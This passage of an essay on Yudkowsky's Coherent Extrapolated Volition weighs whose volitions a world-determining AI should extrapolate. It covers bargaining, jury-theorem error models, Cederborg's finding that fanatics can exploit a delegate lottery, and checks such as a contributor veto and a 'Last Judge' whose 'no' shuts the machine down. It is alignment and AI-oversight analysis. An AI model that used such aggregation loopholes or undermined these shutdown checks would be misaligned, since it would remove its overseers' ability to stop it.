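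Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. A poll offers fixed options to a sample that supposedly represents everyone. Some newer online systems look for statements endorsed by people who otherwise have little in common. Each method relies on a different assumption about what makes a result representative. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use such results to help people understand one another, and they warn against making the results binding. If they are right, even perfectly reflective people could have different collective volitions under different procedures, and the programmers would have to choose a procedure first.

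These studies cannot show what people would want after ideal reflection, because their participants deliberated briefly, with ordinary human abilities, on questions that other people chose. Deliberation may at first bring people together by correcting factual mistakes and showing them one another's reasons. Much longer reflection would reach questions that facts do not settle, where people might begin to diverge like Forethought's walkers. Participants could therefore move closer together in these experiments even if further thought would drive them apart.

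People who deliberate together also have reasons to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, but reflection alone might not have produced it.

### Accepting the collective as a bargain

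People who disagree about both values and fairness may still accept a common decision because they would get less by refusing. Forethought thinks bargaining among people who only partly agree is the most likely way to reach a very good future. In its example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they might create beings who have both.

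This is moral trade on a very large scale, and Nadia could take part. People who want one planet each could let her build temples on most of the others. She could trade much less with Tomas, who wants to fill the universe with temples to a different god. Every site one of them gains, the other loses, so a bargain offers them little except a way to avoid fighting. Nadia might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist. Forethought notes that such conflicts can leave people with similar concerns less to gain from each other than people with quite different ones.

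Nobody knows how many people would turn out to have desires as unlimited as Nadia's. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be ten times as common among such people as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would then make up a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies, and the rest might want the galaxies as trophies.

Bargaining also rewards threats. Forethought imagines that Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob loses whether he gives them to her or refuses. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, so carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value that bargaining had created. People with scruples would be less willing to make threats, and might lose most of what they had.

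A collective dynamic does not have to include this kind of bargaining between volitions. If it counted objections as Yudkowsky first proposed, people who cared about animals could block the cruelty without offering anything in return. But people who are good at making threats have less reason to accept a dynamic that gives threats no weight.

The terms of a bargain depend on when people make it. If they bargained today, someone who mainly wanted comfort and slightly wanted galaxies might give up the galaxies in return for comfort. Once everyone was rich, that person would already be comfortable and would hold out for galaxies. Timing matters for extrapolation too, because the machine could work out what people would accept now or what they would accept after becoming rich.

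MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about convergence and bargaining. The estimate is a personal judgement, but he takes the prospects for compromise seriously and still expects people to miss most of what they might achieve.

### If the agreement were real

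If everyone came to share the same values, extrapolating Ruth's volition would lead to the same outcome as extrapolating the collective's, so the programmers could do either. Forethought suspects that agreement this close would have to come from something outside human nature, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view than for the others. Shared human preferences seem too vague to determine a single future. But strong arguments might also persuade aliens and AIs, and then it would matter little even whether the programmers chose to extrapolate humans. Starting with separate domains would still be worse, because the owners could not change the rules even if they agreed about everything.

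If people agreed only about fairness, starting with one person could still lead to the collective, but that person would have to endorse the same procedure as everyone else and keep endorsing it after gaining power. Viktor would not be a safe choice, because he makes an exception for punishment.

If people would accept the collective only as a bargain, it matters a great deal whether the machine starts with one person's volition or everyone's. Once the machine obeys Ruth alone, Omar and Lena have nothing to offer her and no way to stop her. Before that, she would have agreed to decide together, but this gives her no reason, even after reflection, to consult them now.

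Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of agreement to expect, if any. But if Ruth believes that her volition would give the same answers as everyone's, she should expect to lose nothing by her own standards if she starts with everyone. She could tell Omar and Lena that they would lose nothing if she started alone, but if she were wrong, they would be the ones to suffer. If she still insisted on starting alone, she would have to admit that she doubted her prediction or explain why extrapolating eight billion people might go wrong in ways that extrapolating one would not.

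## Does including other people protect against error or add danger?

Ruth might want the other heirs' volitions included only to protect against error. The machine could extrapolate her badly, and Omar and Lena might then outvote the mistake. But they could also outvote her when the machine had extrapolated her correctly, and among eight billion people some will want things that would harm her. Whether she gains depends on how often extrapolations go wrong, whether they go wrong together, how much other people's volitions differ from hers, and how the dynamic combines them.

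### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. Each voter chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance, p, of choosing correctly, p is above one half, and the votes are independent. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches certainty. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or if exactly two are:

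p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Larger groups do much better, unless the voters are wrong more often than right, in which case larger groups do much worse.

| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Its *Supplement to Jury Theorems* describes how, even when each voter's accuracy is only 0.505, the majority's accuracy climbs towards 1 as the group grows, though more slowly than with more accurate voters.

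The majority of a small group can be right less often than its best judge. If Ruth is right 80% of the time and the other two heirs are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 74% of the time. It takes seventeen people who are each right 60% of the time to do slightly better than Ruth alone.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The question of whether the pond would flood the barn has such an answer, but whether the pond is worth more than the orchard has one only if the heirs are all trying to find the same truth. If Ruth and Lena would still disagree after perfect reflection, Lena's vote against the dam is no evidence about what Ruth would want. On Yudkowsky's account of "right", each may be correctly reporting her own volition.

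### One machine extrapolates everyone

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witness and sat in the same hot room. If the witness lied convincingly, most of them will reach the same wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and they are present in almost every real vote.

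In Yudkowsky's plan the common causes are unusually strong, because one machine extrapolates everybody using one definition of knowing more. Suppose the method has an 80% chance of being sound, and each extrapolated person is right 70% of the time if it is sound and 30% if it is faulty. One person is then right 62% of the time, and a majority of three 67% of the time. A majority of billions is right whenever the method is sound and wrong whenever it is faulty, so adding people never raises the accuracy above 80%.

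We could make the votes independent again by considering the two kinds of method separately, but then the voters would no longer be competent in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for jury theorems. Votes are plausibly independent only once we hold all their common causes fixed, and some of those causes mislead most people. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible.

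Other people's volitions can therefore correct mistakes peculiar to Ruth, such as a poor record of her brain or an unlucky order in which her extrapolated self meets certain arguments. They do little to correct the programmers' mistakes in the method, which the one-way hatch argument is about, because eight billion extrapolations by a faulty method mostly repeat the fault. A collective dynamic could still correct the fault by revising the method, but so could a single-person dynamic.

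### How error compares with distance

A simple model combines the two considerations. Suppose the heirs have agreed on a small pond that spares the orchard, and must decide how many weeks a year to keep its gate closed. The machine estimates each heir's volition with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and has variance σ² (its average square). The errors for any two heirs have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let d be the distance between Ruth's true volition and the average true volition of all n heirs, including Ruth.

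If the machine follows its estimate of Ruth alone, its average squared miss is σ². If it follows the average of all n estimates, some of the error cancels out, but the result is now aimed at the group instead of at her. The average squared miss becomes

d² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging serves Ruth better when this is less than σ², which simplifies to

d² < σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n)

Suppose Ruth would truly want 22 weeks, Omar 20 and Lena 18, and the standard error σ is 3 weeks. The average is 20, so d² is 4 for Ruth and Lena and 0 for Omar. If the errors are independent, the right-hand side is 6, and all three do better with the average. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the right-hand side to 3, and then only Omar does better with the average.

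The next table shows how far from the average someone can be and still gain, measured in multiples of σ.

| Correlation of errors | 3 people | Billions of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Increasing the group from three people to billions makes little difference. More people cancel more of the independent error, but they cannot cancel the shared error or bring the average closer to Ruth's true volition. Someone whose true volition is more than σ from the average never gains, however large the group. Including others therefore protects people with ordinary values better than people with unusual ones.

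If Ruth's extrapolation comes out five weeks away from Omar's, it would be hard for her to tell whether the machine has made a mistake or the two of them really differ. She could learn more by having the machine extrapolate her several times, from separate records of her mind and by different methods. Averaging those results would also remove some of the error without moving the target away from her own volition, so part of the protection against error does not require other people. Averaging would not correct a blind spot that appears in every record of her.

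Where volitions strongly conflict, Yudkowsky's dynamic is supposed to leave things alone; it does not average them. Other people would then protect Ruth mainly from drastic mistakes. If a faulty extrapolation made her want to flood the whole farm, nobody else's volition would match hers, so the farm would not be flooded. But the same protection would also block her unusual wishes when the machine had extrapolated them correctly.

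### A few people who want others to suffer

In a majority vote, people who want to hurt everyone else can do little if they make up only 1% of the population. Some other ways of combining volitions give them far more power.

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates who bargain and vote. Arbital applies the idea to people's volitions. A delegate can spend most of its influence on the question it cares about most, so a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them from a majority that hardly minds either way. The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery would decide the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. No lottery is held, but without this rule any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

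Thomas Cederborg identifies a flaw in this arrangement in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. If the fanatics vote for that punishment, the imaginary lottery gives it a small chance of being chosen. The heretics' delegates would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain than take that chance, so they agree to vote for the lesser one. It can still be horrific if the machine can devise something far worse.

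In a note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, he accepted the objection and gave it numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and the others regard this hell as 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Score heaven at 1, hell at −100 and an empty future at 0. If they make no agreement, the other 99% expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1% can demand every resource in the universe for their own purposes in exchange for not creating hell, and the others do better by agreeing.

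If 2% of people want the hell instead of 1%, the others expect a value of 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so they would accept a future somewhat worse than nothing, as in Cederborg's story. More generally, if a fraction f of people want the hell, and hell is b times as bad as heaven is good, the others expect 1 − f(1 + b), which is negative when f is above 1/(1 + b). If hell were a million times as bad, about one person in a million, or 8,000 out of eight billion, would be enough to make the expected value negative.

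The numbers need not be so extreme. A reader of Cederborg's essay suggests a case with five people, one of them a sadist, where the possible outcomes are cake and spanking. If the other four score cake at 1 and spanking at −5, their expected score from the lottery is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so each would rather have no cake than take part.

Cederborg's example requires fanatics who will settle for the lesser punishment. If they insisted on the worst, there would be no bargain, and the heretics would outvote them, since no lottery takes place. The heretics could outvote fanatics who compromise, too, and concede only because their delegates must act as though the lottery were real.

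Forethought's example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals to get paid, differs from the fanatics' case because Alice does not care about animals either way. A dynamic could exclude threats like hers by counting only what people would want if nobody could pay them to stop, but the fanatics would still want the punishment. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from this lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the machine.

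The flaw is in the rule for what happens without an agreement, and other rules would avoid it. Under Yudkowsky's original rules about agreement, for example, a dynamic would do nothing if people strongly disagreed. Without an agreement, the 99% would then expect 0 instead of −0.01. The fanatics could perhaps block heaven by objecting strongly enough, but they could not use the prospect of hell to push everyone else below 0.

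Other rules favor different people. In *a problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a machine that scores each outcome for every person, rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. The rescaling is supposed to stop people from gaining influence by claiming enormous scores. But suppose Bob gives the highest possible score to one outcome and the lowest to all the others. Because his scores hardly vary, the machine scales them up a great deal.

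With a million possible outcomes, Bob's favourite scores about 1,000 standard deviations above every other outcome. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the best outcome is only about 3.5 standard deviations above the worst. Bob therefore outvotes 288 such people, even if they all share a favourite and rank his last. The number of people he can outvote grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so with about 10²¹ outcomes he would outvote everyone alive.

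Bostrom described his parliament in 2009, and Thomas Cederborg remarks on his forum profile that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade. He takes this as a sign that such proposals are hard to judge in advance. By the one-way hatch argument, we would normally rely on people's volitions to repair a bad rule later. That repair might not be possible here, because the delegates in Cederborg's story vote once, on what machine should come next, and the fanatics bargain over that vote.

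### Helping a group and helping a person

Cederborg thinks replacing the lottery would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose some people's volitions contain wishes about Lena. Under any arrangement in which the machine does what a group wants, billions of others decide which of those wishes it adopts, and Lena has almost no influence. He argues that groups and individuals are "completely different types of things", so we should not be surprised if a machine that helps a group is bad for the people in it. He regards this as decisive against every collective dynamic, at least for ordinary people who do not want to see others hurt.

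Arbital treats helping a group as an extension of helping one person. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you look for a kind they both like and make sure it isn't poisonous. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps toss a coin. This seems like a good way to help them, but we judge it good because of how each person fares, which supports Cederborg's view that individuals are what matter. The example is also easy because neither person wants the other to be thirsty.

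Cederborg's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. Lena has almost no control over other people's wishes about her, but whether this is dangerous depends on what those wishes are and how the dynamic combines them. If most people wish her well or never think about her, and a few malicious people have little influence, she may be quite safe even so. The lottery was dangerous because it combined a lack of control with a rule that magnified malice. Cederborg can reply that designers often fail to notice when a rule magnifies malice, and that the harm to Lena might be far worse than death, so she should not depend on their getting the rule right.

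Cederborg proposes a restriction that would apply equally to everyone. The machine would count a wish about Lena only if the wish showed concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish her would meet neither condition, so her delegate would have nothing to fear from the lottery. Cederborg presents this restriction as necessary for a safe design but does not claim that it is sufficient.

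The restriction would also protect the man who wants to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, since the prude's wish to stop him is a wish about someone else. But the prude might say he is worried about the other man's soul, and an inquisitor could say the same about a heretic. Programmers would have to decide whose idea of well-being counts. If they choose that of the person the wish is about, the inquisitor's wish is excluded, but so is a parent's wish to send an unwilling child to school.

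They would also have to decide what a wish is about. Ruth's wish for a dam is about water, not Lena, but the dam would still dry out the orchard. A wish to stop Omar from attacking Lena is about both of them, and Omar would not approve of it. The restriction also protects only people whose volitions the machine extrapolates. It would exclude a wish to create suffering minds in order to torment Lena, but not a wish to create them for the owner's private pleasure.

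An individual dynamic needs the same kinds of rules at its boundaries. Cederborg's proposal gives each person a domain made up of the wishes that concern them, instead of a piece of land. If people's volitions could repeal the restriction, a majority might take the protection away; otherwise, the programmers would have to define "about" and "well-being" correctly the first time.

Other people can also have a say without a machine adding up their wishes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the total of people's stated preferences may not match their welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that everyone affected negotiate standards for what an AI system may do in a particular role, such as a general assistant. People who want very different futures can agree on such standards, and the strength of a fanatic's hatred would not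 be enough to make it count.

But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind many AI systems with limited roles, whereas Yudkowsky was considering one machine powerful enough to determine the future. Their approach suits that case less well, because deciding what happens to everything is hardly a role with limited standards. If everybody had to agree on the standards, the fanatics could also refuse to agree.

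### A selfish majority and a check by contributors

A large majority can be dangerous under nearly all rules for combining people's wishes, whereas a small minority is dangerous only under some. Arbital describes a harsher version of the 80/20 case, in which 90% of people, even after the best possible extrapolation, would want a world where they had rights but could own and hurt artificial people. They would enjoy this so much that the minority's strong objections could not outweigh it.

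The people building the machine would then have little reason to include the majority. Fairness to the 90% would conflict with fairness to the artificial people. The majority would have no support to withdraw, because in this example it never gave any. The builders also could not claim to be deferring to a wiser process, because its answer would be wrong by their own standards on reflection.

Arbital's remedy is a check by the contributors, whose volition can reject the result computed from everyone's volitions. If it does, a second stage leaves out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects that result too, the machine shuts down.

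Two further precautions keep the check from distorting what it judges. The machine removes any worry an extrapolated person has about being checked, so that people do not shape their wishes to please the contributors. It also removes any thought among the contributors that a later stage might suit them better. They have to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, and may not reject an acceptable future in the hope of a better one.

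The remedy is somewhat unfair. It gives a rich investor a say in whether to reject what everybody else wants, but gives none to a farmer who has never heard of the project. Arbital replies that "our own power may not be used against us", and that people who would regret having built something have no duty to run it. This argument is more convincing as a reason to shut the machine down than to run it without part of other people's volitions, because in the second stage the contributors are using their power to shape everyone's future while leaving out some of what everyone wants.

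The check limits what contributors can gain, since even selfish ones could not choose their favourite future. But if the contributors shared the majority's indifference to artificial people, they would approve the first result, and the check would achieve nothing.

The second stage might also fail to remove the selfish majority. People who would own artificial slaves may care sincerely about other humans, and might consult them even if they had all the power. The machine would leave out their wish to own slaves only if the "others" they are supposed to care about include artificial people. Otherwise, the same majority returns in the second round, and the contributors can only shut the machine down.

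The check also gives little protection against a faulty method, because the same machine extrapolates the contributors' volition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the result for everyone is horrible, and the contributors' volition independently rejects 90% of horrible results. A horrible result then gets through 1% of the time. If half the horrible results come from a fault that also corrupts the contributors' extrapolated judgement, so that they approve every result in that half, the chance rises to 5.5%.

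A living person who looked at the result might catch such a fault, but would also be tempted to interfere. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build the machine, look at its plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule it, they lose what they could have learned from it. If they refuse to look on principle, an unnoticed error might turn their world into paperclips. Arbital's compromise is an observer like the Last Judge, who can tell the programmers only yes or no. It suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

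### Choosing better judges

Programmers could extrapolate only the wishes of people with good judgement, instead of including everyone and then checking the result. Yudkowsky rejected this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thought that giving more weight to wise and kind people "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that programmers who defined wisdom and kindness themselves would be taking over the world by proxy.

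*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes starting with only the wishes of people who have won Nobel science prizes. It argues that losing a vote is a tiny harm compared with all the joy and suffering at stake, and that the group would control only the first dynamic, which could later include everyone.

The essay also makes several practical arguments. Recording seven billion brains in detail might be impossibly expensive, and some people would refuse to take part. If the machine then shut itself down, as Yudkowsky allows, the project would have disrupted the whole world for nothing, and people would be less willing to try again. A failed attempt with a few scientists would waste only money and the scientists' time. A small group with similar values should also have volitions with less spread and muddle, which would make the programmers' job easier and leave less time for a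 careless rival to finish first.

The essay also expresses doubt that most people would turn out kind under extrapolation, and predicts that scientists would do better. It warns that even a harmless majority might choose an ignoble future, such as endless physical pleasure, because the finer values of a few people would get lost among the common values of the rest.

The first reply beneath the essay argues that Nobel winners differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation already supplies. There is no obvious reason to think great scientists are especially good people. The essay also admits that a small group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology. People who resemble one another are likely to make similar mistakes, which would raise ρ in the error formula, and the group's average might be further from the volition of anyone outside it.

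The jury theorem also suggests that choosing better judges gains little if ordinary judges are moderately good. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so more accurate judges could add only about two percentage points. A selected group has a large advantage only if ordinary people's extrapolated volitions are barely better than chance, are usually wrong, or share mistakes that the selected people don't make. Anyone who believes one of these things needs evidence for it and must explain why extrapolation would fix the scientists' faults but not everyone else's.

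One commenter points out that programmers could take a random sample instead, or call for volunteers and screen out sociopaths. A random sample would require far fewer brain records, and nobody would have to decide who is wise. In a sample of 10,000 people, the share holding a given opinion would usually be within one percentage point of the share in the whole population. But a group making up one in a million people would have only about a 1% chance of being represented. The sample would therefore leave out most groups that small, whether they were fanatics or had noticed a danger everyone else had missed.
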